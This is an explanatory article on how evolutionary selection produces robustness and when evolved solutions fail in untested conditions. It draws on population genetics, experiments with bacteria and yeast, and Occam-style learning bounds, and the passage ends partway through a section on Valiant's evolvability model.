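# Robustness from evolutionary testing: when evolved solutions generalise to new conditions and when they fail

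## What evolution tests, and two kinds of robustness

Robustness from evolutionary testing is the reliability a system gains from a history of selection, in which variants that performed worse left fewer copies than variants that performed better. Organisms get it from natural selection, and engineers produce it when they evolve circuits or computer programs. Training an AI system keeps the adjustments that raise a score, which is close enough to selection to raise the same question of what past selection implies about performance in new conditions. A system can be very dependable in the conditions its ancestors met and still fail outside them, and some of those failures do harm. Software engineers also use "evolutionary testing" to mean evolving test inputs that expose faults in a program, which is a different subject.

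### Mutation, selection, drift and fitness

A mutation is a change in an organism's DNA, often a copying error, and it occurs regardless of whether it would help the organism. The University of Minnesota's *Mechanisms of Evolution*, an introductory text, illustrates what happens next with a population of green and brown beetles. Birds spot the green beetles more easily and eat more of them, so the brown beetles leave more offspring. The offspring inherit their parents' colour, so brown becomes more common. This is natural selection, and it requires only variation, inheritance and a difference in reproduction.

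Brown can also spread by accident. If someone steps on several green beetles, the next generation contains more brown ones, although colour played no part in the deaths. Biologists call such chance changes genetic drift. Drift does not produce adaptations, and it often eliminates useful mutations while they are still rare. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that if carriers of a mutation leave 1 + s surviving offspring on average where everyone else leaves 1, a single new copy escapes chance loss with a probability of about 2s (reviewed in Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026, *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*). A mutation that increases surviving offspring by 1% is therefore lost about 98 times in 100.

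Fitness is often measured as the average number of surviving offspring, which depends on the environment. *Robustness in a Variable Environment* (Gluck, McNamara and colleagues, 2012) gives an example. A bird lays either one egg or two. The chicks' calls attract predators, so a nearby predator finds a one-egg nest with probability 0.1 and a two-egg nest with probability 0.9. With a predator nearby, one egg yields an average of 0.9 surviving offspring and two eggs yield 0.2. Without one, the averages are 1 and 2. If half of all nests have a predator nearby, one egg averages 0.95 and two eggs average 1.10. Selection then favours two eggs, even though two-egg nests do very badly when a predator is nearby. One egg has the higher average only when predators threaten more than about 59% of nests.

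The same calculation works for any design g and any set of conditions e:

W(g) = Σ p(e) · w(g, e)

Here w(g, e) is how well design g does in condition e, p(e) is how often that condition occurs, and W(g) is the design's fitness. A condition with p(e) = 0 adds nothing to the sum. Two designs that perform differently only in such a condition therefore have the same fitness, and selection cannot distinguish them, even if one would thrive there and the other would die at once.

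A condition can also be too rare to affect the outcome of selection. Suppose a mutation raises reproduction by 10%, but only in a situation that one individual in 1,000 meets. Its average advantage is 0.0001. In a population of 1,000 asexual organisms, the standard formula gives it a chance of about 1.1 in 1,000 of eventually taking over, against 1 in 1,000 for a mutation with no effect, so the outcome depends almost entirely on drift. The *tested domain* of a system is therefore the set of conditions under which selection or training has compared alternatives, weighted by how often each occurred. An *untested condition* is one that never occurred, or occurred too rarely to affect the result.

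These weights come from the past, mostly the recent past. Gluck and colleagues describe a population that lives through an occasional El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that disturbs weather roughly every five years. Just after an El Niño year, the population is better adapted to another one, although the next year will probably be normal. The future p(e) may not resemble the p(e) that shaped the system, and for some hazards nobody can give a probability at all, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

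The simple average needs correcting when conditions change for the whole population at once, because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. *On geometric mean fitness* (Autzen and Okasha, 2022) shows that in the simplest models, the type with the highest geometric mean eventually dominates. This mean is the product of the offspring numbers in each condition, each raised to the power p(e). In the egg-laying example, if predators came to every nest in half of the years and to none in the other half, laying one egg would have a geometric mean of √(0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.95 and laying two would have √(0.2 × 2) ≈ 0.63, which reverses the ranking. A single condition with no survivors makes the product zero, so an annual plant that germinates all its seeds every spring can have the best average and still die out in the first bad year, while a plant that keeps some seeds dormant persists.

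Autzen and Okasha add that the rule holds for large populations over long periods. In a small simulated population of annual plants, Smith and colleagues found that germinating about 80% of seeds a year maximised long-run growth, while a considerably lower rate gave a new lineage its best chance of surviving the first 20 generations. A condition that never occurs still has no effect. Any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, so the condition drops out of the product just as it drops out of the sum.

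### Performance curves and the two kinds of robustness

Gluck and colleagues define robustness as the extent to which a system maintains its function under disturbance. They picture it as a curve of performance against some feature of the environment. Car engines, for instance, perform worse in extreme cold and extreme heat, and one engine's curve may be flatter than another's. In their hypothetical example of a foraging animal, the environment varies on a scale from 0 to 10. One policy is the best available at 2 but fails catastrophically at 3. A second policy does worse at the low end, but its performance varies much less. Which is better depends on how often each condition occurs and how much harm a collapse in performance does.

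Biologists have measured many curves of this kind for temperature. Arnoldi, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *A universal thermal performance curve arises in biology and ecology*, reanalysed more than 2,700 data sets, on traits from the running speed of lizards to the growth of bacteria, and found that most follow a single shape once each is rescaled:

y = eˣ(1 − x)

In this formula, y is performance as a share of the maximum, and x is the distance from the best temperature, in units of the gap between that temperature and the critical temperature at which performance reaches zero. Performance peaks at x = 0. Being too hot reduces performance much more than being too cold by the same amount. An organism keeps about 74% of its maximum performance when it is one unit too cold, but none when it is one unit too hot.

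Arnoldi and colleagues explain the curve's shape as the product of two processes. Biochemical reactions speed up exponentially with warmth, and some other process eventually cuts performance off, but the curve is nearly the same whatever that second process is. Trinity College Dublin's summary of the work, *What goes up must come down* (2025), reports that optimal temperatures range from 5 to 100 °C across species, so evolution has shifted and stretched the curve a great deal without changing its shape. If that is right, selection never directly set an organism's performance at a temperature its lineage never met, and that performance follows largely from chemistry and from where the curve sits at other temperatures.

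A performance curve alone does not show which of its points lie in the tested domain. Identifying them requires the history of selection or training, which also lets us distinguish two properties. *Robustness inside the tested domain* is continued good performance across the variation that occurred during selection or training. *Generalisation beyond the tested domain* is good performance in untested conditions, without further selection or training. Selection directly favours only the first, because it cannot favour a trait for benefits that have yet to occur, as *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2015) points out. Natural selection lacks the kind of theory that lets an engineer prepare an engine or bridge for a load never encountered before.

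### Three designs with the same record

In a toy problem, the right answer to a signal x is 2x, and only the signals 1, 2 and 3 ever occur. Three designs answer all of them correctly. One is a stored table with three entries, another is the rule "double the signal", and the third is the rule 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), whose extra term is zero at every tested signal.

| Design | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 (untested) | Outcome at x = 4 |
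|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | 2 | 4 | 6 | no answer | stops responding |
| 2x | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | extends |
| 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 | misfires, if a wrong answer does harm |

All three have perfect records, and repeating the same tests would never distinguish them. If x = 4 turned up once in 100 trials, the doubling rule would score 1.00 and the others 0.99, so selection could favour the doubling rule. Until then, which design a population carries depends on which mutations happened to arise, on the resources each design needs to build and run, and on drift.

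The last column lists the possible outcomes outside the tested domain. A solution *extends* when it keeps giving good responses. It *stops responding* when the new condition doesn't trigger it. It *misfires* when the mechanism still operates but produces a harmful response. A misfire can hurt an animal more than a good response would help it, because eating an unfamiliar berry may kill the animal, while ignoring the berry only means missing a meal.

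*Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) gives a biological counterpart to the table and the rule. A nervous system might recognise the exact outline of a rattlesnake and no other snake, or it might recognise what snakes have in common. Both detectors work where rattlesnakes are the only snakes. If another venomous species arrives, only an animal with the broader detector flees from it, though that animal may also flee from a piece of rope.

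Adding tests reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The rule 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) passes the three tests for every value of c, but at x = 4 it gives 8 + 6c, which can be any number. A fourth test at x = 4 would eliminate every rule in this family except plain doubling, but a rule with the extra factor (x − 4) in the product can pass all four tests and still be wrong at x = 5. Kouvaris and colleagues call this under-determination, meaning that several solutions fit the past cases equally well. Learning theory bounds how often a short rule that fits the past cases will be wrong, assuming that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

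The size of the error also depends on how far a new condition is from the tested ones. At x = 2.5, which is also untested, the faulty rule gives 4.625 instead of 5, an error most organisms could tolerate. At x = 10 it gives 524 instead of 20. If the mechanism is smooth, an untested condition between tested ones is often less dangerous than one outside their range. The stored table has no answer at 2.5 either.

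In the toy problem the designs tie, but selection can also favour the design that will fail. *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity* (Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan, 2025) illustrates this with a numerical example in which each environment has four signals. The first signal has strength 2 in every environment. The second has strength 5 in environment A, the third has strength 5 in environment B, and the fourth has strength 5 in environment C, which is absent during selection. All other signals are zero. A detector that splits its sensitivity equally between the second and third signals scores about 3.5 in both A and B. A detector of the same overall sensitivity that relies on the first signal scores only 2, because that signal is weaker. Selection on average performance in A and B therefore favours the split detector, even though it scores 0 in C, where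 the other would still score 2.

### Robustness to mutations is a separate property

So far the design has stayed fixed while its surroundings changed. A system may also keep working when the design itself changes, and biologists distinguish the two cases by whether the disturbance is heritable. *In silico genetic robustness analysis of microRNA secondary structures* defines genetic robustness as insensitivity to mutations and environmental robustness as insensitivity to environmental factors. A design can have one without the other, as the doubling problem shows. An error in one entry of the stored table spoils one answer, while an error that turns 2x into 3x spoils them all. The table has more places where an error can occur, but each error does less damage. However, the table still gives no answer at x = 4, where the formula does.

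In living things, the two kinds of robustness often go together. *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* draws on deletions of nearly all non-essential yeast genes and reports that losing a gene generally has correlated effects on resistance to mutations, environmental change and random fluctuation. *Adaptation of turnip mosaic potyvirus to a specific niche* reports that a plant virus adapted to a single host was less robust than its ancestor both to mutations and to its environment, although the comparison rests on two strains. One explanation, from *Simple biological controllers drive the evolution of soft modes*, is that heat and mutations push a cell's state in the same easily disturbed direction, so a mechanism that corrects one also corrects the other.

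If so, tolerance of mutations could be a by-product of selection for coping with the environment. The simulations in *The variability of evolvability* fit this explanation. Gene networks that evolved in variable environments withstood mutations better than networks from constant ones, though the model did not select for this directly. But the link is not general. *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* used computer models of the metabolism of several hundred bacterial strains to compare the number of carbon sources each can grow on with its tolerance of gene loss, and found that the first does not explain the second.

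Resistance to mutations is not evidence of how a system will respond to untested conditions. Embryos resist many mutations and ordinary disturbances, but a heat shock or a dose of ether at the wrong stage can send their development down a different path. *Evolution of phenocopying in a dynamical model of developmental trajectories* recounts that the result is often a phenocopy, a specific and repeatable abnormality that looks like a known mutant.

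## What happens to performance in conditions that are not tested

Performance in untested conditions changes over the generations, even though selection does not control it. Some mutations disable abilities that organisms seldom or never use. These mutations can persist and spread because they do their carriers little or no harm, a weakening of selection that biologists call *relaxed selection*. Other mutations spread because they help in the tested conditions, and they change performance elsewhere as a side effect. This is an example of *pleiotropy*, in which one mutation affects several traits. Decay through disuse alone tends to be slow and nearly always makes performance worse, whereas side effects can arise as fast as adaptation itself and may make performance worse or better.

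### How often organisms must use an ability to keep it

Suppose organisms need an ability in a fraction p of generations, and having it in those generations raises reproduction by a fraction s. Averaged over all generations, selection for the ability is about ps. Let u be the chance per generation that a mutation disables it. Mutation creates new disabled copies at a rate of u, while selection removes a fraction ps of those already present, so the disabled share of the population settles near u/(ps). If ps is smaller than u, that share reaches 1 and the ability disappears. It can also disappear if the population size N times ps is below about 1, because drift then outweighs selection.

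With s = 0.1 and u = 10⁻⁶, ps is 10⁻⁴ if organisms need the ability once in 1,000 generations. That is 100 times u, so only about 1% of the population lacks the ability, provided N is well above 10,000. If organisms need it once in a million generations, ps is 10⁻⁷, a tenth of u, and no population is large enough to keep it indefinitely.

A population loses an untested ability slowly if keeping it does not reduce fitness. Each generation produces Nu new disabled copies, and each copy has a 1/N chance of taking over by drift. The population therefore loses the ability at a rate of u per generation, or about once in a million generations in this example. An ability that depends on many genes is lost sooner, since a mutation in any of them may disable it. Regaining such an ability is much harder than losing it, because only a few mutations will repair it.

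The ability disappears much faster if keeping it reduces reproduction. If the reduction is 1%, disabled variants that start at a frequency of about u become common in about ln(1/u)/0.01, or 1,400, generations. Frequent use could still preserve the ability, but only if ps exceeded 0.01. With s = 0.1, organisms would have to need the ability in more than one generation in ten.

### Long gaps and extreme conditions

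The average ps does not show how the occasions for using an ability are spaced. In *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis*, Masel, King and Maughan (2007) modelled adaptive plasticity, the ability to adjust to environmental change. In their model, changes come at a rate θ per generation, and each one kills every individual that lacks the ability. Between changes, mutations disable the ability at a rate m, and the disabled variants have an advantage c because carrying the ability lowers fitness.

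They calculated τ, the average time until a population in a constant environment loses the ability, and found that it depends mainly on the term 1/(m + c/2). With m = 10⁻⁶, this term is a million generations if the ability does not reduce fitness and about 200 if it reduces fitness by 1%. Population size N has little effect, because τ grows only with its logarithm.

When mN is above 1 and Nθ is much larger than 1, the ability lasts for an average of at least 10⁸ generations if τ is greater than 18/θ. In other words, the environment must change more than 18 times, on average, in the time the ability would take to disappear in a constant environment. The number has to be this large because a single long gap between changes can eliminate the ability. If changes come at random, the probability that a gap is at least 18 times the average length is e⁻¹⁸, or about 1 in 66 million.

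The rule that ps must exceed u is much too lenient in such a case. When a change kills everyone without the ability, s is 1, so with u = 10⁻⁶ the rule allows an average gap of up to a million generations between changes. If τ is a million generations, the condition from Masel and colleagues allows only about 56,000. In a group of populations linked by migration, the requirement falls to 1.3 changes in the time τ, presumably because migrants from populations that kept the ability can resettle places where others died out.

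Rare conditions pose a further problem when the response has to vary in strength. In biology, a reaction norm is the relation between a condition and the trait it produces, such as the relation between temperature and an insect's adult size. Because extreme conditions are rare, the response to them depends mostly on genes that selection has tuned in milder conditions. That response will be useful if the same genes govern the trait in both mild and extreme conditions and the best response changes smoothly between them, but otherwise it may be harmful.

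*Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* argues that, with few genetic constraints, a reaction norm could take any form in conditions that organisms had rarely met, much as the rules in the doubling problem agreed at every tested signal but could differ elsewhere. It predicts that constraints will narrow the possibilities in practice. Many responses level off at a physiological limit, since body size cannot increase forever. Others become exaggerated when an organism's internal regulation breaks down. Extending a straight line from the ordinary range can therefore predict too much change or too little.

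Short experiments often find little loss of plasticity, as slow neutral decay would suggest. In *Plasticity predicts evolution in a marine alga*, 16 lineages spent 400 generations in a stable environment. Plasticity stayed the same in 12 of them and increased in four. Plasticity fell in 10 of another 16 lineages grown in stable conditions with high carbon dioxide, but arrested growth in the ancestor may explain that result.

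*Environmental heterogeneity does not affect levels of phenotypic plasticity in natural populations* reports a similar result in fruit flies. It compared freshly caught Danish flies with a population that had spent more than 100 generations in the laboratory. Average performance differed in nearly every trait, but plasticity differed only for development time, which was less plastic in the laboratory flies.

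### Lost spores in laboratory bacteria

The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* survives starvation and heat by forming spores, which are dormant cells with tough coats. Forming spores takes many genes and a lot of energy, and it is useless while food is plentiful. Researchers kept five populations for 6,000 generations in a rich medium that suppresses spore formation. Three populations lost the ability completely, and in the other two it declined severely.

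Maughan, Masel and colleagues (2007), in *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation*, used simulations and statistical models to work out why. Neutral decay was enough to explain the loss in four of the five populations, though this doesn't prove that decay was the cause. The fifth population seems to have lost sporulation because selection favoured the loss. For neutral decay to remove an ability within 6,000 generations, u would have to be roughly 1 in 6,000, far above the 10⁻⁶ in the example above. Such a high rate is more plausible because sporulation depends on many genes and because one evolved strain carried mutations in DNA-repair genes.

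Selection on other traits may also have sped up the loss of sporulation. *Increased fitness and alteration of metabolic pathways during Bacillus subtilis evolution* reports that variants with small colonies spread through four of the five populations between generations 1,000 and 2,000. Brown, Fishwick and colleagues describe one such strain, which could no longer sporulate, move, take up DNA or make several nutrients, but competed better than before. When a strain takes over an asexual population, all the mutations in its genome spread with it. A mutation that disables sporulation can therefore spread quickly without giving any advantage of its own. This is called hitchhiking.

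*The population genetics of phenotypic deterioration in experimental populations of Bacillus subtilis* (2006) reported that all the populations lost the ability to grow on a minimal medium, which requires cells to make their own nutrients. The pattern suggested that selection caused the loss in one experimental environment but was inconclusive in the other.

Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025), in *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, gave bacteria fresh nutrients at frequent intervals. Spore production had fallen by the fourth transfer and kept falling until the experiment ended after 11 transfers. Separate populations changed in parallel, in both behaviour and genes. Loss over so few transfers is too fast for neutral decay. The speed and the parallel changes fit selection against making spores when food will soon return.

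*Evolving a plant-beneficial bacterium in soil vs. nutrient-rich liquid culture* found that fewer than 200 generations in nutrient-rich broth greatly reduced the fitness of another spore-forming species, *Priestia megaterium*, in most soils and may have disrupted its sporulation. When such bacteria are grown in a laboratory before being added to farmland, good growth in the flask may therefore go with poor survival in the field.

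In nature, many lineages have lost sporulation independently. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* calls the relative importance of neutral decay and selection in these losses unresolved. Even when a cell doesn't use its sporulation genes, it must copy their DNA at every division. If the small amount of energy this takes is enough for selection to act on, deleting the genes is an advantage, and the loss will happen much sooner than it would through neutral decay.

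### The dispute over unused nutrients in *E. coli*

Since 1988, Richard Lenski's long-term experiment has kept 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in flasks where glucose is the main food. Each day, researchers move 1% of every culture into fresh medium, which allows about 6.6 doublings. In *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, Cooper (2000) examined how well the bacteria could still use 93 nutrients. After 20,000 generations, the range they could use had narrowed on average, although they rarely lost the ability to use a nutrient completely.

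The losses could have come from neutral decay or from antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a mutation that helps bacteria grow on glucose harms their growth on other nutrients. Three of the 12 populations had become "mutators", with faulty DNA repair and a mutation rate about 100 times the normal one. Under neutral decay, these three should have lost many more abilities than the rest, but Cooper found no significant difference. He favoured antagonistic pleiotropy for this reason and because most losses came early, when the bacteria were adapting fastest.

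Researchers traced the cause in detail for one nutrient, the sugar ribose. All 12 populations had lost the ability to use it by generation 2,000. A mobile piece of DNA beside the ribose genes caused deletions at an exceptionally high rate, and bacteria with only this deletion grew slightly better in the experimental medium. The loss therefore spread through both frequent deletions and a small direct advantage, helped by hitchhiking with other beneficial mutations.

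Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, challenged the wider conclusion by questioning the earlier work's measure of nutrient use, which was respiration in unshaken plates. When they repeated the test, the evolved bacteria appeared to have become worse even on glucose, although their competitive fitness on it had risen by about 70%. The test also failed to detect one population's new ability to grow on citrate. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and nutrient, the bacteria respired but did not grow.

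They then measured growth directly in shaken plates, mostly on nutrients for which the respiration test had shown widespread losses. Each count below is the number of strain and nutrient combinations. The counts for normal lines at 20,000 generations and for mutators at 50,000 come from subtracting the published counts from the totals.

| Generation | Mutation rate | Faster than ancestor | Slower than ancestor |
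|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Normal | 118 | 58 |
| 20,000 | High | 47 | 41 |
| 50,000 | Normal | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000 | High | 39 | 115 |

At 20,000 generations, growth had improved more often than it had declined, even on nutrients the researchers never supplied. By 50,000 generations, the mutators had deteriorated badly, while the normal lines still showed more gains than losses. Neutral decay predicts this difference. If mutations disabled an unused ability at a rate of u = 10⁻⁶ per generation, a normal line would have about a 5% chance of losing it in 50,000 generations. If the rate were 100 times higher throughout, the chance would be about 99%.

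A temperature test supported this explanation. Random mutations often make proteins less stable, so cooler conditions should partly restore their function. Leiby and Marx took 50,000-generation strains that could no longer grow on particular nutrients at 37 °C and retested them on those nutrients at 30 °C. Growth returned in 35 of 61 cases among mutators and 6 of 23 among normal lines. Mutators from generation 20,000 showed no such pattern, so faulty DNA repair did not itself cause the sensitivity to heat.

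Antagonistic pleiotropy still explains some losses, including part of the ribose case. It may also explain changes in temperature tolerance. Cooper's thesis reports that evolved populations grew faster at moderate temperatures but slower at extreme ones, mostly because of changes in the first 2,000 generations. *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations* (Cooper, Bennett and Lenski, 2001) found that mutators had declined no more than the others at the extremes. The study measured growth directly, so the problem with the respiration test does not affect this result. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) later described decay and trade-offs as processes that can operate at the same time.

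The *E. coli* results also show how hard it is to know what selection has tested. Glucose was the only usable food the researchers supplied, but the bacteria excrete acetate, and dead cells release other compounds. By 20,000 generations, the strongest and most general improvement on another nutrient was on acetate. One lineage specialised in feeding on the remains of neighbouring cells. Selection had therefore tested growth on more foods than the researchers supplied.

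Chemical similarity to glucose also did not predict which abilities *E. coli* would keep. Leiby and Marx used a computer model of its metabolism to compare the reactions each nutrient requires, and found no significant relation between similarity to glucose and changes in growth. Undetected foods may partly explain this, as may mutations in regulatory genes that the model leaves out. An untested condition can resemble a tested one by a sensible measure and still produce a different result.

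### Side effects that matter only in distant environments

Counting losses does not measure how many traits a helpful mutation alters. Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov (2020), in *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy*, studied this using 292 mutants from an earlier experiment in which yeast had evolved with limited glucose. Most had a single beneficial change. In 188 it was a doubling of the whole genome, while many others had a mutation in one of a few genes that restrain growth when nutrients run low.

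Each mutant carried a DNA barcode, so the researchers could grow them all together. They mixed one part mutants with nine parts ancestor and moved a sample to fresh medium every 48 hours, after about eight generations of rapid growth. They sequenced the barcodes at five time points to measure how fast each mutant became more or less common relative to the ancestor.

The experiment measured fitness in 45 environments. Nine were repeats of the original condition, which differed slightly because nobody can keep temperature and ingredients exactly constant. Sixteen others changed fitness by no more than about two standard deviations of the variation among these repeats, which made 25 environments near the original one. The remaining 20 changed fitness more and counted as distant. Some of these contained salt or drugs, and others had a different interval between transfers.

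The researchers then looked for the smallest number of traits that could explain the results. In their model, the fitness f of mutant i in environment j is a sum over traits k:

f(i, j) = Σ t(i, k) · v(k, j)

Here t(i, k) is the mutant's effect on trait k, and v(k, j) is how much that trait matters in environment j. The traits are statistical patterns in the fitness data, and nobody has yet matched them to measurable features of the cell.

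An invented example shows how the ranking of two mutants can reverse in the model. Suppose mutant A has effects of 1 and −2 on two traits, and mutant B has effects of 0.9 and 1. Near home the traits have weights of 1 and 0.01, so A scores 0.98 and B scores 0.91. In a distant environment with weights of 0.2 and 1, A scores −1.8 and B scores 1.18. Selection at home would favour A because its harmful effect on the second trait has almost no weight there.

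Kinsler and colleagues could detect eight traits above the measurement noise in their yeast data. They built a model from 60 mutants and 24 of the nearby environments, then tested it by predicting the fitness of the other 232 mutants in the nearby environment they had left out. One trait explained 85% of the variation on average, five explained 95.1% and all eight explained 96.2%. The three smallest traits therefore added only about one percentage point in nearby environments.

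Some of those small traits became important in distant environments. When the interval between transfers rose from two days to six, so that cells went hungry for much longer, the five-trait model explained 25% of the variation and the eight-trait model explained 46%. The three smallest traits therefore accounted for about 45% of the variation that the eight-trait model explained. They accounted for 17% with a one-day interval and very little in some other distant environments.

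The mutants that performed best in the original condition had mutations that cut short the protein made by the gene IRA1. But in a medium with 0.5 M table salt, their average fitness fell to −4.2 per growth cycle, on a scale where the ancestor scores zero. They also did much worse than the ancestor when transfers were five to seven days apart. These mutations appear to stop cells from storing carbohydrate when glucose runs low, which gives the cells a head start when food returns but leaves them vulnerable to stress and long starvation.

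Selection in the original condition favoured some yeast mutants that did well in very different conditions and others that did very badly there. Mutants of the genes PDE2 and GPB2, which both restrain the same growth pathway, had similar fitness in the original condition. In the salty medium, however, the fitness of the PDE2 mutants fell to an average of −3.4, while the GPB2 mutants showed no comparable sensitivity. Yeast with a doubled genome kept a similar advantage in all 45 environments.

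These hidden effects were weakly detectable in environments similar to the home environment. A model whose traits came only from the 25 nearby environments explained between 29% and 95% of the variation in the distant ones. In the salty medium it explained 72%, while a one-trait model based essentially on fitness at home did worse than guessing the average. The model could predict how untested mutants would do in a new environment, but only after the researchers had used the 60 training mutants' performance there to estimate how much each trait mattered.

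Eight is a minimum, since more precise measurements or more environments would probably reveal further traits, each with a small effect in conditions close to those in which the organisms evolved. In *Extreme Sensitivity of Fitness to Environmental Conditions*, Kinsler, Schmidlin and colleagues (2023) later found that measured fitness varies considerably even between replicates of one experiment, apparently because tiny environmental differences that are hard to avoid turn a single intended condition into several slightly different ones.

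A mutation in *B. subtilis* shows the same effect. When researchers grew a wild strain in a common laboratory medium, a change in one regulatory gene, degU, appeared within a week. It weakened the bacterium's biofilms, swarming and release of protein-digesting enzymes, but improved its fitness against immune cells. *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication* reports that the mutant formed spores as efficiently as its ancestor in the laboratory medium, but less efficiently in a medium that resembles conditions inside a host. Testing sporulation only in the medium where the mutant evolved would have missed this difference.

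Adapting to one kind of stress can also leave animals more vulnerable to another. *Loss of transcriptional plasticity but sustained adaptive capacity* describes copepods, tiny crustaceans, that had adapted to warmer and more acidic water. When food was scarce, their egg production was 67% lower than that of control lines, and their survival was 70% lower. The cause could be side effects of the adaptive mutations or the energy needed to live in warm, acidic water, but the experiment does not show which.

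### How far evolved effects extend

*The Effects of Evolution are Local* (2005) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from experiments on fruit flies (*Drosophila*), arguing that biologists cannot safely extend an evolutionary result from one setting to another. Selection on one trait often changes a second, but five things broke such connections in the experiments: inbreeding, a new environment, selection on a new trait, selection over a longer period and a different genetic background. At least one of these is almost certain to occur as a population evolves, so the article concludes that there is little hope for a universal theory of how adaptation to one setting affects other traits.

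The yeast experiment supports the part of this argument about new environments, since the best mutants in the home environment were among the worst in salt. It did not examine inbreeding or long-term selection, and it followed mostly single mutations, so the evidence about those complications comes from the flies. An effect that depends on the environment can still be predictable. The same eight traits accounted for much of the yeast's performance in distant environments, once the researchers knew how much each trait mattered there.

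Performance can also improve outside the tested domain. Most of the early changes in growth that Leiby and Marx recorded on nutrients other than glucose were improvements. Some probably came from leftover acetate and dead cells, and others from mutations with benefits that carried over. For example, one known mutation improves the system that brings glucose and several other sugars into the cell.

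## Why short solutions tend to generalise, and the limits of that argument

A *compact adaptation* is one short rule or mechanism that handles many cases, rather than a separate response stored for each. An example is a bacterium's system for taking in several sugars. An improvement to such a mechanism can help in conditions that selection never tested. Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, gives a reason to trust a compact solution with a long record of success. There are few short rules, so it is unlikely that any bad one will pass every test by luck.

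### How many tests a rule needs

Suppose each test is an independent random draw from some mix of cases. A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction q of cases passes m tests in a row with a probability below (1 − q)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−qm). There are 2ᵇ possible rules of b bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. The probability that at least one bad rule among them passes every test is therefore at most 2ᵇ · exp(−qm). Setting this equal to a small number d and solving for q gives

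q = (b ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m

With confidence 1 − d, any b-bit rule that passes all m tests has an error rate of at most q. For 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.7% for a 100-bit rule and 69% for a 10,000-bit rule. The second bound is useless because random guessing on yes-or-no questions is wrong only half the time. A 10,000-bit rule has room to store one yes-or-no answer for every test, so although it may be correct, passing them all is no evidence that it has captured a pattern.

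Blumer and colleagues developed this argument in *Occam's razor* (1987), building on work that Judea Pearl published in 1978. They proved that an efficient learner needs only a rule that fits the observations and is close to the shortest possible. This is useful because finding the shortest rule can take an impossible amount of computing.

The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, by Kearns and Vazirani, explains that the rule may grow longer as tests accumulate, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of tests. If its length in bits is the square root of that number, the bound falls from 0.7% at 10,000 tests to 0.07% at a million. A stored table grows by at least one bit with every new case, so its bound never improves.

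The same formula gives the number of tests needed for a chosen error rate, which is how Li, Tromp and Vitányi present it in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*. For 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%, a 100-bit rule must pass about 7,200 tests and a 10,000-bit rule about 693,000.

All of this applies only to new cases from the same mix as the tests. The faulty rule in the doubling problem makes no errors on the signals 1, 2 and 3, so the bound holds for it however badly it does at 4. Even within the mix, a rule with an error rate of 0.7% could fail every time in a condition that makes up 0.7% of cases. If that condition later became common, the rule would usually be wrong.

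The tests must also be independent, and in evolution they often are not. A thousand generations in one unchanging climate are much closer to one test of a lineage's response to climate than to a thousand. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) points out that the effect of relaxing the independence assumption is often hard to assess, so learning theory offers little help here.

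### Why simplicity itself is not what the proof uses

The proof depends on the number of candidate rules, so it would work equally well for a small set of complicated rules. The statistician Cosma Shalizi illustrates this in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He imagines numbering all possible rules and considering only those whose number has the form p^(p^p), where p is a prime no larger than the number of tests. With 10,000 tests there are 1,229 such rules, and most of them are enormously long. If one of them passed every test, its error rate would be at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

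An arbitrary set of 1,229 rules, however, will almost certainly contain none that passes. Keinath-Esmail and Louis stress that a learner needs a set of candidates that is small but still contains the right rule or a good approximation to it. Trying the shortest rules first, then longer ones until one fits, is a practical way to get such a set without knowing much in advance.

Their article answers the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, who argued that a method favouring the most complex rules would learn just as well. They reply that there is often no most complex rule, since anyone can write the same rule at greater length. Shalizi considers this reply unfair to Herrmann. But all of them reject the idea that the theorem shows that simpler rules are more likely to be true.

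A rule's length also depends on the language it is written in. A language could have a single symbol for 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) and need a long expression for 2x. The bound is therefore valid only if the language is fixed before the tests. Otherwise, anyone could invent a short name for whichever rule happened to pass. For an organism, the nearest thing to a language is what genes and cells can easily build, and a mechanism that is simple to build may follow a rule that looks complicated when written out.

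No single language works for every problem. The "no free lunch" theorem of machine learning shows that, averaged over all possible patterns, every learning method does no better than random guessing. Short rules succeed because many patterns that people and organisms meet have regularities that a suitable language can express briefly.

### Evolution as a restricted form of learning

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, applied learning theory to natural selection. In his model an organism follows a rule r that turns a combination of conditions x into a response. Each condition is either present or absent, such as whether the cell is currently making a certain protein. An ideal function f gives the best response to every combination, and responses are +1 or −1. The organism's performance is

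Perf(r) = Σ D(x) · f(x) · r(x)

where D(x) is how often the combination x occurs. Each right response adds a point and each wrong one subtracts a point, so performance runs from −1 to 1. As in the fitness sum W(g), a combination that never occurs adds nothing.

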